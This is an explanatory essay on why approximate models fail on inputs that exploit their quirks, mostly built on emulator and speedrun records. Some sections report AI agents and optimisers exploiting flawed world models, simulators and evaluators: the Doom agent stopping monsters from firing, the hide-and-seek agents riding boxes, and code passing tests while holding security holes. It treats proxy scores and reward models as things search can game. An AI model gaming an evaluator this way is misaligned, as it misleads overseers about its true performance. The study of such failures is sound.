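# Why approximate models fail on the inputs that exploit their quirks

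## What an approximate model is and how its errors get found

An approximate model is a substitute for a real system that is easier or less expensive to use and that people use to predict what the system would do. Aircraft engineers test wing shapes with a quick calculation before running a slow one. Players run old games on emulators, which are programs that imitate a console's hardware on another machine, and AI companies train chatbots against automatic graders because human graders are slow and expensive. Such a model can match the real system on almost every input and still be badly wrong on a few. Those few matter little until a person or an automatic procedure tries many inputs and keeps the ones with the most striking results.

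In January 2020 a user told the developer of mGBA, a Game Boy Advance emulator, about a glitch in *Pokémon Emerald* that let players run their own code on the real console. In every emulator the developer tried, the game hung on a black screen instead (mGBA, 2020).

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) to dodge fireballs inside a neural network's learned copy of the video game *Doom*. In some runs, the agent survived by moving in a way that kept the copy's monsters from ever firing. The trick doesn't work in the real game, so an agent that relies on it fails there.

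### Omitted and spurious behaviour

Philosophers of science call the part of the world that a model stands in for its *target*. The target can be a console, a wing in flight or a standard such as human judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* points out that no scale model matches its target in every respect. A small wooden car in a wind tunnel, for example, has the real car's shape but not its material. Everyone who uses the wooden car knows about that mismatch, but a *quirk* is harder to see. It is a behaviour that the target or the model has and the other lacks, and that ordinary inputs seldom reveal.

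The *Pokémon* glitch depends on *omitted behaviour*, something the target does that the model leaves out. The glitch sends the game into a loop that reads from addresses where no memory exists until it gets a suitable value. On the console it does get one, usually within half a minute, because the hardware that transfers the music data leaves a number on the shared wiring for one instruction. The emulators did not reproduce this leftover number, so their loop ran forever.

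The *Doom* agent relied on *spurious behaviour*, which is anything the model does that the target does not. In the learned copy of the game, the player's movements affected the monsters' fire so strongly that the agent could move to put out a fireball that was already forming. Emulators have spurious behaviour too. For example, a platform in *Super Mario 64* drifts slowly upward in Nintendo's own emulator for the Wii but not on the original console.

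Monsters can also fail to fire because the copy leaves out their shooting altogether. When Ha and Schmidhuber turned the randomness in their copy's predictions down almost to zero, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so almost any way of playing earned a perfect score in the copy.

When a model runs as a program, an omission easily leads to behaviour that the real system doesn't have. Philosophers distinguish idealisations that leave properties out from idealisations that distort them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the classical model of the solar system as an example of both, since it ignores almost everything about the planets except their positions and treats them as perfect spheres. Some philosophers hold that a description that only leaves things out can still be true as far as it goes, but a running program has to do something next even where its model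 is missing a detail. For example, 11 of the 256 possible byte values correspond to no instruction on the Game Boy's processor, and a real Game Boy that reaches one freezes permanently. Some emulators skip the byte and continue. According to the Glitch City Wiki's *Emulator behavior differences*, a glitch can then do things that it never does on the console, such as corrupting a saved game.

An *exploit* is an input that gets a high score or an unintended effect because of a quirk. An exploit that relies on behavior found only in the target, like the *Pokémon* glitch, works on the target but looks useless in the model. One that relies on behavior found only in the model looks excellent there and fails on the target. The same happens when the model lacks a danger that the target contains, which is why the agent did so well in a model whose monsters could not shoot.

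### Why models leave out rare details

Copying each detail of a system takes work, and most details add little. According to the Glitch City Wiki, most emulator developers aim for emulation that is "good enough" to play games. The Game Boy has a stretch of addresses called echo RAM that repeats another stretch of memory. *Verifying console/emulator behavior with 8F* (TheZZAZZGlitch, 2016) reports that several emulators omit echo RAM because hardly any software used it. A glitch that runs code through an item called the Coin Case fails on those emulators.

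The leftover number in *Pokémon Emerald* shows how much work a single detail can take. The mGBA developer spent many hours over more than three years finding the cause, and even then the fix was a workaround. A proper fix would need an emulator that reproduces the console's timing cycle by cycle, which mGBA does not do.

A model that learns from examples depends on the data it is given. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their model of *Doom* on 10,000 recordings of an agent acting at random, which misses many of the situations a skilful agent would reach. They attribute most failures of this kind to situations far from those in the recordings.

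Designers of hand-built simulators also leave things out because they never think of them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, observes that a simulator contains only the behaviour its designers foresaw and chose to enforce, while human players fill the gaps with common sense. In one account, Baker and colleagues ran a hide-and-seek experiment in a playground that at first had no outer boundary, and the hiding agents learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it for ever. After the researchers closed off the playground, the seeking agents learned to ride on top of boxes, because the physics engine let an agent push itself along even when it was not standing on the ground.

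Tests on ordinary inputs rarely show such losses. The natural way to test an emulator is to run games on it. Before the *Emerald* glitch, mGBA's developers knew about the missing number mainly from a *Hello Kitty* fashion game that would not start and a *Sonic* pinball game that could hang while loading a save.

The usual way to put this is in terms of two measures. *Average error* is how wrong a model is over typical inputs, and *worst-case error* is how wrong it is on the input where it does worst. Write t(x) for the target's response to an input x, m(x) for the model's response, and p(x) for the share of ordinary use that x makes up. Then:

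- average error = the sum, over all inputs x, of p(x) × |m(x) − t(x)|
- worst-case error = the largest value of |m(x) − t(x)| over all inputs x

An input that almost never comes up has a p(x) close to zero, so even a large error on it adds almost nothing to the average. The worst-case error isn't weighted by p(x), so a rare input counts as much as a common one.

### Where the inputs come from

The average is a fair guide as long as inputs come from ordinary use, which includes slips and random faults. Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, calls a program that has to cope with such faults "Murphy's computer". With ordinary inputs, errors turn up about as often as the inputs that cause them.

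Things change when somebody picks the input to make the system fail. Schneier calls this "Satan's computer", a phrase from Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer*, which discusses the short exchanges of messages that computers use to establish who is who on a network. Researchers routinely found faults in well-known exchanges years after publication, even though an exchange may have only two to five messages. Anderson and Needham attribute this to an opponent who can alter messages at will. Such an opponent can ignore the typical case and go straight to whichever one the designers failed to check.

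An optimiser is a procedure that tries many inputs and keeps those that score best. It needs no ill will and no information about where the model is wrong. (*Search* is the general word for any such process, whether a person, an optimiser or a training algorithm carries it out.) Ha and Schmidhuber's optimiser produced many versions of the agent, favoured the ones that survived longest and made new versions from them. Versions that happened to stop the monsters from firing survived longest. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) lists *speedrunning*, the sport of finishing video games as fast as possible, with animal mimicry and financial arbitrage as cases where an approximation becomes a liability, but the paper is mainly about the liability that the optimiser itself creates, with no adversary present.

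Dharna and colleagues retell an older example from electronics that involved no simulator. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to wire up a circuit that would produce a steady signal at 25 kilohertz, and they scored each circuit on a two-millisecond sample. The algorithm produced a circuit that scored almost perfectly but gave no steady signal. The circuit was a radio receiver that picked up waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, and these were stable enough over two milliseconds that the score did not distinguish it from a working oscillator.

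### A model that is wrong on 100 inputs in a million

Suppose a model scores a million possible inputs and gets 100 of them wrong. An input drawn at random has a 0.9999 chance of being scored correctly. The chance of seeing no errors in 1,000 draws is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%, so nine in ten testers who draw that many would report that the model is flawless. A tester needs about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

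Suppose correct scores run from 0 to 10, and a search goes through all million inputs and returns the one the model scores highest. If the model gives an 11 to each of the 100 inputs it gets wrong, the search will always return one of them, but if it gives them −1 instead, the search never will. The error rate is the same in both cases, so the testers could not have told them apart by counting errors.

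Errors on the low side also matter, because the search misses the best input if it is among the 100. Somebody who looked for glitches only in an emulator would have missed the one in *Pokémon Emerald* in much the same way. But the searcher still finds a good input and has a correct score for it. For an adversary, errors in either direction may be useful. A spammer, for example, wants a message that a filter rates as less suspicious than it is.

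Few real searches cover every input. Suppose the wrong inputs are again the ones with an 11, and a search draws inputs at random and keeps the one the model rates highest. The more inputs it draws, the more likely it is to end up with a wrong one, because it keeps a wrong input whenever it draws one. That happens about 10% of the time with 1,000 draws, 63% with 10,000 and more than 99.9% with 100,000.

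The example is deliberately extreme. If the model gives a 5 to an input truly worth 2, a full search is unharmed, because it will still choose an input correctly scored 10. Most optimisers also move from good inputs to slightly better ones rather than drawing at random. Depending on where the errors lie, they may never come near them or may move directly towards them. We can't tell from arithmetic alone which will happen in a given training run.

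### Policies, rewards and evaluators

Much of the search that goes into training AI systems is *reinforcement learning*, or learning by trial and error. An agent acts and receives a number, the *reward*, and the training algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more likely. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that learns to put away a mug, with positive reward for bringing the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training aims to find the policy that collects the most reward in the long run. A language model is also a policy, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

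An approximate model can take the place of the surroundings in which the agent acts. A learned model that predicts what follows an agent's actions, like the copy of *Doom*, is a *world model*, and *model exploitation* means that a policy does well in a world model because the model is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives this a precise form. Let J_model(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect in the model, with later rewards counting for less, and let J_real(π) be the same quantity in the real environment. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

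J_model(π) > J_model(π′) and J_real(π′) > J_real(π).

In words, the model ranks the two policies in the opposite order from their true values. The definition depends only on this order, not on the size of the errors. A model that added five points to the value of every policy would have a large average error but would still pick the best policy every time. The model with 100 wrong inputs in a million has a tiny error rate but can pick the wrong policy every time. According to the paper, accurate prediction is in this sense necessary for efficient planning but not sufficient for safe planning.

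An approximate model can also replace the target in judging how well the agent did. If the target is human approval, or the correctness of a long argument, each verdict takes a person's time, and a training run may need millions of them. An *evaluator* is a system that scores outputs in place of the target. It may be a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's preferences or labels to give a numerical score, which serves as the reward in training; an *AI judge*, a language model instructed to grade another model's output; or a set of automatic tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the answers. Dharna and colleagues mention code that passes its tests and still contains security holes. The evaluator gives a *proxy score*, which stands in for the *true score* that the target would give. For Bird and Layzell's circuit, the proxy score came from the two-millisecond sample.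 The researchers got closer to the true score when they connected an oscilloscope and saw the frequency jumping about.

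## Records from emulators: programs that depend on hardware details

An emulator imitates a machine that people can still buy and test. When the emulator and the console behave differently, somebody can run the same program on both and trace the difference to a single instruction. Emulator developers also write at length about their mistakes. A developer known as Near wrote one of the fullest of these records, about the Super Nintendo, a console from 1990.

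### Where an emulator saves effort

A game is a long list of instructions for the console's processor. An emulator reads the instructions in order and changes its own copy of the console's memory as the processor would change the real memory. This would be fairly easy to get right if the processor worked alone, but it runs at the same time as the console's graphics and sound chips, and an emulator usually has to switch back and forth between them.

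The chips keep time by a clock, and each tick is a *cycle*. The Game Boy Advance's processor runs at 16 million cycles a second. *Cycle accuracy* means, roughly, that everything in the emulated console happens on the right cycle relative to everything else. To explain why this is hard, the mGBA developer describes an imaginary console in which every processor operation takes two cycles, while the graphics chip reads a value from memory and draws a pixel on every cycle. A cycle-accurate emulator does half of the processor's operation, draws a pixel, does the other half and draws another pixel. This requires working out what happens in each half and storing the unfinished operation in between, both of which make the emulator slower.

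*Cycle-count accuracy* is easier. The emulator runs the whole processor operation first, then draws the two pixels and backdates them so that the total time is correct. The picture is usually the same, but it can differ if the second half of the operation changes the value that the graphics chip needs for the first pixel. The console has already drawn that pixel with the old value, while the emulator draws it with the new one. mGBA emulates the Game Boy Advance this way, and its developer argues that newer consoles have protections that make such collisions very rare.

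On the Nintendo DS, the processor puts drawing commands in a queue of limited length, and a single instruction can add several commands. If the queue fills up partway through an instruction, the console pauses the processor until there is room. An emulator that treats instructions as indivisible cannot do this. The mGBA developer's DS emulator worked around the problem by processing part of the queue immediately, which the developer acknowledged was incorrect.

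Another shortcut is to draw a whole line of the screen at once. The Super Nintendo produces its picture pixel by pixel, but Near's *State of Emulation II* (2007) reports that every emulator of it at the time worked line by line. Drawing by the line takes about 15,750 steps a second, while following the graphics chip's clock takes about 10.75 million. Near calculated that for each second of play, a mid-range Pentium 4 would need more than 1.2 seconds just to switch between the chips that often.

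*High-level emulation* goes further by replacing a chip, or the console's built-in software, with new code that has the same visible effect but doesn't follow the same steps. According to the mGBA developer, modern consoles practically require this, but it makes proper timing between the parts nearly impossible. Near's extreme example is UltraHLE, an early Nintendo 64 emulator that was very fast and whose only official release ran two games.

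### Cycle position 512

In the article, Near announced that bsnes, the Super Nintendo emulator Near had been writing for almost three years, ran every known game without a known bug, leaving out the extra chips that some cartridges contain. Near also described three workarounds that bsnes needed to do this, all because it drew the screen one line at a time.

The first involved games that change a graphics setting partway through a line. Many did so by accident, because they missed the short gap between lines meant for such changes. On the console, the change affects only the rest of the line and is often invisible, for instance because the part already on screen was transparent. An emulator that draws the whole line with one setting can get all of it wrong. Near mentions two flickering lines that players saw in various emulators, one at the top of *Super Metroid*'s status display and one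 between the two halves of the screen in *Super Mario Kart*.

bsnes therefore had to pick one moment in each line at which to draw it. Near adjusted the moment by hand until as many games as possible worked, and settled on cycle position 512. Two cycles earlier, *Battle Blaze* broke. Four cycles later, a different game broke. Nothing special happens in the console at position 512. It was simply a number that suited the existing games, so a new game could easily have needed another one.

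No setting of the second workaround worked for every game. Some games switch to a different set of images for their sprites (the small movable pictures that make up characters and objects) while the screen is being drawn, and the timing varies between games. Near could have bsnes look up the new images one line early or not, but either way some games lost a line of graphics.

The third was for *Uniracers*, a unicycle racing game. The Super Nintendo keeps its sprite data in a memory that games must not write to during drawing, because the graphics chips are using it. A write at that time still lands somewhere, but in 2007 nobody knew what determined where. Other emulators put the data where the programmer had aimed it, so a faulty program could look fine in the emulator and then fail on the console. *Uniracers* was the only commercial game known to make such writes, and it worked only if they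 all landed at address 0x0218. (The prefix 0x marks a number in base 16.)

Near could send all forbidden writes to an arbitrary address and leave *Uniracers* broken, or send them all to 0x0218. Near considered neither option more accurate. The project's supporters unanimously preferred 0x0218 when Near asked them, and Near adopted it while still calling it a hack. bsnes now matched the console on the only known commercial game that broke the rule. The real destination might have depended on the sprites already on screen, the timing of the write or other settings, any of which could have differed in another program. Three years later, in *State of Emulation III* (2010), Near reported that developers had worked out the exact behaviour and that bsnes no longer needed the workaround.

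### Can anyone show that an emulator is perfect?

One of the two reasons Near gave for why complete accuracy is out of reach is that the console itself doesn't always give the same output for the same input. Electronic parts vary within their tolerances and interfere with each other, and the crystals that set the clock speed differ between consoles. An emulator could imitate this with random numbers, but then players could no longer replay a recording of their button presses and get the same game.

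Later measurements of the console's sound chip support Near on this point. The chip is specified to run at 32,000 samples a second, but emulator programmers noticed in 2007 that real chips ran at about 32,040, and they had to use that number to keep some games from breaking, according to *SNES consoles appear to run faster with age* in Tom's Hardware. In 2025 Alan Cecil, who runs a robot that plays games on real consoles, asked owners to measure theirs. The 143 responses averaged 32,076, with warm consoles ranging from 31,965 to 32,182, according to *Speedrunners Left Scratching Their Heads* in Robots Over Dinosaurs. Cecil suspects that the chips speed up as they age, as 404 Media reported in *Super Nintendo Hardware Is Running Faster as It Ages*, but there is little data from the consoles' first decade to compare with. The variation between consoles is more certain, and it shows that no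 single rate is right for all of them.

Near's other reason is that nobody could verify a perfect emulator even if one existed. A thousand people could play through every game and still never trigger some event in one of them. An emulator can also be wrong about something that no existing game uses. Near could claim that two people outside the project had tested the whole library of around 3,000 games, and that Near had fixed every bug they and others found. Near expected more bugs to appear.

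Until shortly before 2010, *Speedy Gonzales* froze in every emulator when the player hit a switch needed to finish level 6-1. Because of a bug, the game waits for a value that a data transfer leaves behind on the console, much as in the *Pokémon Emerald* glitch. This time, though, players ran into the problem just by playing through level 6-1, without looking for a glitch.

Near and others had worked out the processor and sound chips with test programs that performed an operation at one cycle position after another and recorded the results. The graphics chips were especially hard to verify because they send their pixels straight to the television, and a program running on the console can't read them back. In *Edge of Emulation* (2020), Near gave the example of *Full Throttle Racing*, which changes a scrolling setting somewhere between cycles 40 and 80 of a line. The text on screen comes out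 right only if the chip has already made an internal copy of part of the old setting. So the chip must make its copy before cycle 40, but developers can't tell from the game whether it does so at cycle 39 or cycle 5. A developer who picks too early a cycle may break another game, and would have to retest more than 3,500 titles to find out.

Near compared this with algebra. The equation 3x + 7 = 22 has one solution, x = 5. But 2x + y = 120 has infinitely many, including x = 30, y = 60 and x = 10, y = 100. A correct picture is like the second equation, because many combinations of values for the chips' hundreds of unknowns could produce it. Emulator developers before Near had often accepted any change that made a game work, then found that it broke other games, which Near called "whack-a-mole".

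Near thought that people could get around the problems of testing an emulator by running programs on it. They could photograph the chips at high magnification and copy their circuits transistor by transistor, which would reveal the internal copies directly. *SNES PPU docs*, an online collection of notes on the two graphics chips, listed the tracing of both as completed by 2024. A finished tracing lets developers check much of what they previously had to guess, but it doesn't automatically produce a correct emulator, and it can't remove the differences between individual consoles.

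### What accuracy costs

Near described the tradeoff between speed and accuracy as half of a bell curve. At the fast end, an emulator that gives up a little speed can run many more games. Further along, each improvement slows the emulator more and fixes less. In 2007, bsnes already needed a then-recent Core 2 processor to run at full speed. Near expected that drawing pixel by pixel would raise the requirements by an order of magnitude and fix no games at all. ZSNES, an older emulator that usually favoured speed over accuracy, could run some games at full speed on a 233 MHz Pentium II, according to Ars Technica's *"Super ZSNES" is a stab at a modern SNES emulator* (2026).

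The forecast was too pessimistic. The pixel-by-pixel version, which Near finished in 2010, made the emulator about 40% slower. Near had found a way to let the processor and graphics chips run out of order and synchronise only when they had to. Near had also assumed that it would be too slow to reproduce the shared-memory conflicts of the SA-1, an extra processor in cartridges such as *Super Mario RPG*. But *State of Emulation V* (2019) reports that bsnes now had timings about 99% accurate and ran roughly 20% slower as a result.

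The mGBA developer also doubts that accuracy has to take so much processing power. Near deliberately kept the code readable, as documentation of the console, and didn't optimise it much. mGBA's emulation of the original Game Boy aims for cycle accuracy and is still fast, because it handles operations in batches and splits a batch only when two chips interact. So the curve describes what Near knew how to do in 2007. Extra accuracy still takes some processing power, but nobody can use the curve to predict how much.

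By 2019 Near thought that the best Super Nintendo emulators differed from a given console only slightly more than real consoles differed from one another. The main remaining weakness was the timing of individual pixels, which was sometimes off by a few cycles. These errors mattered so rarely that bsnes still drew most games a line at a time by default. In 2026 the original developers of ZSNES returned with a new emulator, Super ZSNES.

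### Why ordinary games hit such details

None of the developers of these games were trying to defeat an emulator, and most of the games appeared before anyone had written a good one. The developers tried each game on the real console, changed what failed and kept what worked, whether or not the official documentation allowed it. Near believed that the *Uniracers* developers had noticed where their forbidden writes were going and got the game past quality control. That is a guess, but it would explain how the game could rely on an address that its own programmers probably couldn't have explained. The *Speedy Gonzales* developers may never have known that they depended on anything unusual, since the switch worked on their machines.

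Once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each behaviour that users can observe, no matter what the documentation promises. Software engineers call this *Hyrum's law*, after the Google programmer Hyrum Wright. The Super Nintendo had thousands of games, so there was a fair chance that at least one of them depended on even a very obscure behaviour of the console.

Developing a console game is a weak form of search. A studio tries many versions of a program and keeps the ones that work on the console, including any that work only because of a hardware quirk. The finished games therefore fit the machine better than they fit its manual, and an emulator written from the manual will fail on some of them.

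Programs developed on an emulator can also come to depend on the emulator's mistakes. The Super Nintendo takes several steps to multiply or divide, and a program that reads the answer too early gets an unfinished result. Emulators used to supply the finished answer immediately. Amateur programmers unaware of the delay wrote programs that worked in the emulator and failed on the console, until Near added the delay to bsnes. Near knew of no commercial game that relied on getting the answer immediately, which makes sense, because the commercial studios had tested on the console. Some amateur programs from the era of older emulators have never run on real hardware. By 2019 Near had come around to supporting them in bsnes, which meant copying the older emulators' mistakes.

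### A rounding error in *Mario Strikers Charged*

Dolphin emulates later Nintendo consoles, the GameCube and the Wii. Both have an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which games use heavily for movement and collisions. TASVideos, a site for speedruns made with emulator tools, announced that Dolphin now emulated this instruction accurately. It reported that people had checked recorded replays from several games, including *Mario Kart Wii* and *F-Zero GX*, and that they matched the console.

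In 2025, online matches of the football game *Mario Strikers Charged* still went out of sync between Dolphin and real consoles. A player called Feder traced the problem to the fmadds instruction, and flacs reported it in *fmadds does not match hardware*. For one set of three numbers, the console returned 0xBF55BF17 and Dolphin returned 0xBF55BF18.

The codes stand for −0.83494705 and −0.83494711, which are adjacent numbers in the 32-bit format the game uses. The three inputs are 50, about −0.0166989 and about 1.3 × 10⁻²².

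1. The product of the first two numbers is about −0.83494708, exactly halfway between the two neighbours.
2. The third number is positive, so adding it moves the total a tiny bit towards zero. The nearest 32-bit number is now −0.83494705, which is the console's answer.
3. Dolphin did the calculation in a 64-bit format and then converted the result to 32 bits. The 64-bit format holds about 16 decimal digits, too few to register the third number, so the total stayed exactly halfway.
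4. The rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0. That is −0.83494711.

The shortcut can fail, even though 64 bits seem like more than enough for a 32-bit answer. In a 2010 discussion on the mailing list for GCC, a widely used compiler, one person proposed the same shortcut and recalled a rule that rounding twice does no harm if the intermediate format has more than twice as many digits. Joseph Myers replied that the shortcut was unsafe and described the same halfway case.

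Random tests would rarely have caught the error. If both factors are random 32-bit numbers, only about one product in a million falls exactly halfway between two neighbouring 32-bit numbers. When one factor is 50, which has very few binary digits (110010), about one product in 25 does. The third number also has to be tiny without being zero, and the tie has to round the wrong way. Even so, a game that often multiplies by a number like 50 can run into the error far more often than random tests would.

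A difference in the eighth decimal place is far too small to see on screen. But a game calculates each position from the one before, so the positions on two machines that start with this difference can move further apart, until a shot goes in on one machine and misses on the other. Build 2512-211, which came between the December 2025 and March 2026 releases, fixed this by storing, as a separate number, the part that a rounding step would lose. *Mario Strikers* players confirmed that the fix worked.

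In March 2026 a player named Fawe reported another problem with the new release. *Falling through solid floors in Mario Sunshine since 2603* described Mario falling through a star-shaped platform in *Super Mario Sunshine*. At a developer's request, Fawe tried earlier builds and traced the problem to 2512-211, the build with the rounding fix. One developer suspected that Fawe's old processor had no multiply-add instruction, which would make Dolphin use an alternative method. But two developers couldn't reproduce the fault, even when they forced Dolphin to use that method. In late May 2026 the report was still open and the cause was unknown. The rounding fix may be another case where fixing one game broke a different one, or the fault may lie in Fawe's computer.

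### Why bug reports don't give an error rate

These records are very good evidence of how the failures happen, because anyone with a Wii can give it the three numbers and check the answer. But people file bug reports when they notice something wrong, so the reports can't be used to count the errors nobody noticed.

*Air Strike Patrol*, a Super Nintendo game about a fighter plane, draws the plane's shadow by briefly dimming the screen in the middle of a few lines. Emulators that drew each line at a single brightness left the shadow out, and nobody noticed because the game otherwise looked fine. In 2007, the game was among those that bsnes ran without a known bug. Near found the shadow after switching to pixel-by-pixel drawing, and discovered that it shows where the bombs will land, which makes the game much easier.

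Some errors are also much more likely to be reported than others. Players quickly complain about a frozen game, but a wrong last digit may go unnoticed for years unless people need two machines to agree exactly, as online players do. Counting reports would therefore make freezes look more common, and rounding errors rarer, than they are.

Compatibility figures don't solve this either. PlayGround.ru, a Russian games site, reported in July 2026 that Dolphin could run 97.8% of GameCube and Wii games, and that 69% of Wii games worked without errors. These figures count whole games, and each game has an enormous number of possible situations, most of which no player will ever reach. A game can also count as working despite a fault nobody has found, as *Air Strike Patrol* did for years.

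## Records from speedruns: players who search for glitches

The studios that made console games mostly ran into hardware quirks by accident, but speedrunners look for quirks on purpose, because a glitch that carries a character through a wall can save minutes. Many search in an emulator, where a glitch may come from the game, the console or a mistake in the emulator.

### Saving, retrying and keeping what works

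In 2003 a video circulated online that showed a player finishing *Super Mario Bros. 3* in 11 minutes without dying. Linux Journal's *Meet TASBot, a Linux-Powered Robot Playing Video Games for Charity* reports that other speedrunners called it a fraud because the player, Morimoto, had made it with an emulator's tools. The most important tool was the *savestate*, a snapshot of the emulated processor and memory. Whenever a stretch of play was less than perfect, Morimoto could go back to an earlier snapshot, try again and keep the best attempt. The result was a *tool-assisted speedrun* (TAS), a recording of button presses that plays through the game from power-on.

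The method needs an emulator that always produces the same result from the same savestate and button presses. TASVideos accepts a new emulator only if a player can load one savestate ten times and the game continues in exactly the same way each time. The site is less strict about accuracy, and its rules describe deliberate concessions as inevitable.

Players can also leave the retrying to a program. A bot made millions of attempts for one glitch in *Mega Man*, as a site administrator remembered it. Alyosha writes emulators and has tested many of the site's runs on real consoles. In 2026, Alyosha expressed surprise in *Posts for Alyosha* at how soon an AI system had shortened a tool-assisted speedrun.

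Players search for glitches in an emulator, but the run is meant to show what the real machine allows. TASVideos forbids techniques that work only because of emulation bugs. It doesn't require players to test their runs on a console, though some do. A replay device plugs into the controller port and sends the recorded presses, and if the run plays through correctly, the site lists it as *console-verified*. Replays work because many old consoles have no source of randomness apart from the player, so the same presses from power-on should give the same game. The first console replay of a complete *Super Mario Bros.* run was in 2011.

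### A platform that rises for three days

Some players of *Super Mario 64* try to finish it with as few presses of the A button as possible, which is hard because A makes Mario jump. By 2018 they needed only one press for a run that collects 70 stars, according to a progress report from the Wii emulator project Dolphin (2018). That press was in a level called Bowser in the Fire Sea, where Mario has to climb a pole and jump off it.

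The level also has platforms that bob up and down in lava. A player named Andru was using the Wii version, which runs the original game in Nintendo's own Nintendo 64 emulator. Kotaku Australia reported that Andru left the game idle and came back to find the platforms higher than before. If they rose high enough, Mario could skip the pole.

The rise comes from rounding. The game calculates a platform's new height in a 64-bit format and then stores it in a 32-bit format, which holds fewer digits. The Nintendo 64 rounds to the nearest number that fits, but the Wii version cuts off the extra digits, which always moves a number towards zero.

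The effect is easier to see with a machine that can store only whole numbers. Suppose a platform starts at a height of −100 and alternately moves up 0.6 and down 0.6.

- With rounding to nearest, the first move gives −99.4, stored as −99. The second gives −99.6, stored as −100. The platform is back where it started.
- With digits cut off, the first move gives −99.4, again stored as −99. The second gives −99.6, but this too becomes −99. The platform is now one unit higher, and it gains another unit in each cycle.

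A platform at +100 would sink by one unit per cycle for the same reason, and one centred on zero would stay there. All three cases occur in the game, according to Ukikipedia's *Wii VC Round-to-Zero*. The platforms at the bottom of Bowser in the Fire Sea are below zero and rise, those at the top are above zero and sink, and those in another level, Lethal Lava Land, are exactly at zero and don't drift.

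The real drift is much slower. At heights between −4096 and −2048, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 1/4096 of a unit apart, and cutting off the digits moves the platform by just under half of that gap on average. The game updates the platform 30 times a second, so the speed is

127/256 × 1/4096 × 30 × 3,600 ≈ 13 units an hour.

A player who spent ten minutes in the level would see the platform rise about two units. The platform also slows down as it rises, because 32-bit floating-point numbers lie closer together near zero. Past a height of −2048 it moves at about 6.5 units an hour, and its speed halves again at −1024, −512 and so on. It takes about three days to get high enough, rather than the eight that players first expected.

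### Why the platform stayed put in Dolphin

Players needed a Wii emulator to build a tool-assisted run around the drift. They tried Dolphin, but the platform didn't rise, and one of them reported this as a bug.

Dolphin can run a game's instructions in two ways. Its interpreter works through each one in full, while its *just-in-time (JIT) compiler* is much faster because it translates them into instructions for the computer's own processor. When a developer called JMC47 turned off the compiler's handling of floating-point numbers, the platform began to rise. The interpreter was correct, so the developers could find the fault by comparing the two, without running tests on a Wii. The fault was in the step that converts a 64-bit number to a 32-bit one.

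Nintendo's emulator had set the Wii's processor to round to nearest, not towards zero as the developers first thought. But the software was putting a 64-bit number into a register and reading it back as a 32-bit number, and the processor's documentation doesn't define the result. The real chip drops the digits that don't fit. Dolphin's fast path skipped the details of the conversion and rounded according to the setting, so it produced the result the game's programmers would have wanted instead of the one the Wii produces.

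Another developer, phire, had written an accurate conversion years earlier and checked it against the hardware. It was switched off because, as JMC47 explained in Dolphin's *Rounding differences in SM64 (VC) (JIT bug)*, "we thought no game would ever rely on the behavior". The team repaired phire's code and used it in build 5.0-8009 to replace the shortcut that had hidden the drift, with no visible loss of speed in games.

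The drift is spurious behaviour in Nintendo's emulator, because the platforms stay at the same height on a real Nintendo 64. The old Dolphin omitted the drift that occurs on a real Wii. These two errors cancelled out, so a tester who compared the game in Dolphin with the game on a Nintendo 64 would have found that the platforms behaved identically.

Ethan White tried the trick on a console. He started waiting on 27 May 2018 but missed his target when he finally tried to slide-kick off the platform. He succeeded on 20 June, according to Ukikipedia. Six days later, another player collected a star in the level using a Nintendo 64 emulator altered to make the same rounding error. TASVideos allows runs of games that Nintendo re-released for newer consoles, so what it counts as an emulation bug depends on the machine the run is meant for. A run can exploit errors in Nintendo's own emulator, but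 not a bug that exists only in Dolphin.

### Runs that no console can reproduce

In *Seaquest*, a submarine game for the Atari 2600, players normally lose a life when they touch an enemy submarine. In a run published by TASVideos, a player called morningpee moved far enough into an enemy to score points on every frame without dying, and reached the maximum score of 999,999 after only 1 minute 39.80 seconds of button presses.

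The trick worked only in an early version of the emulator BizHawk. Alyosha worked out in *Seaquest* that this version placed the enemy submarine one pixel too far to the left. On a real Atari, the player dies just before getting deep enough. The site doesn't withdraw published runs, so this one stayed up until Lobsterzelda (2021), in *Submission #7064*, offered a replacement that plays through 90 levels without the trick. The replacement is slower, at 17 minutes 1.97 seconds, but under the site's rules a slower run replaces a faster one that depends on a known emulator bug.

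A one-pixel error cut more than 15 minutes from a 17-minute run. It would hardly affect the average error, and someone playing *Seaquest* normally would probably never notice it.

In *Impossible TASes*, Alyosha asked how many other published runs were like this and gave *Paperboy* as another example. The game arranges the customers' houses according to how many processor cycles pass between power-on and a certain point in the program. The emulator used for the published run got this number so wrong that the run takes place on a street no real console would produce.

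The *Mega Man* glitch was not a third case, although it looked like one. The game's cartridge holds more than the console can access at once, so the game switches between sections called banks. It first switches to bank 6 and then records the switch in memory. Once a frame, an interrupt makes the processor pause the current code and run another routine, which uses that record to restore the right bank when it finishes. If the interrupt comes after the switch but before the game records it, the routine restores the old bank and the game continues with the wrong part of the cartridge.

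Using an emulator called FCEUX, the bot had found button presses that put the interrupt in that tiny gap. The same presses failed on the console. In BizHawk, a more accurate emulator, the interrupt came two instructions too early. Alyosha then found other presses that triggered the glitch in both BizHawk and a third emulator, Mesen. The fault is in the game's own program, but the bot had fitted its button presses to FCEUX's timing. A trick that fails on a console may therefore still be real and need only different timing, although no timing would have helped in *Seaquest*.

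### Desynchronisation

A replay device sends its button presses whether or not the game is doing what it did in the emulator. If the console takes one frame longer to load a room, the game may receive every later press too early. Players call this *desynchronisation*, or a desync. At a charity event in 2014, a recorded run of the spaceship game *Gradius* desynced after about a minute, and the ship flew into a volcano.

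An emulator error is only one possible cause. In Alyosha's *Console De-Verified*, a forum thread for runs that fail on consoles, players traced failures to several different sources:

- In *Daiku no Gen-san*, a Game Boy game, the character failed to finish a level in the emulator but finished it every time on the console. A second emulator agreed with the first down to the cycle. Both had the timing wrong for sprites at the left edge of the screen while the background scrolls.
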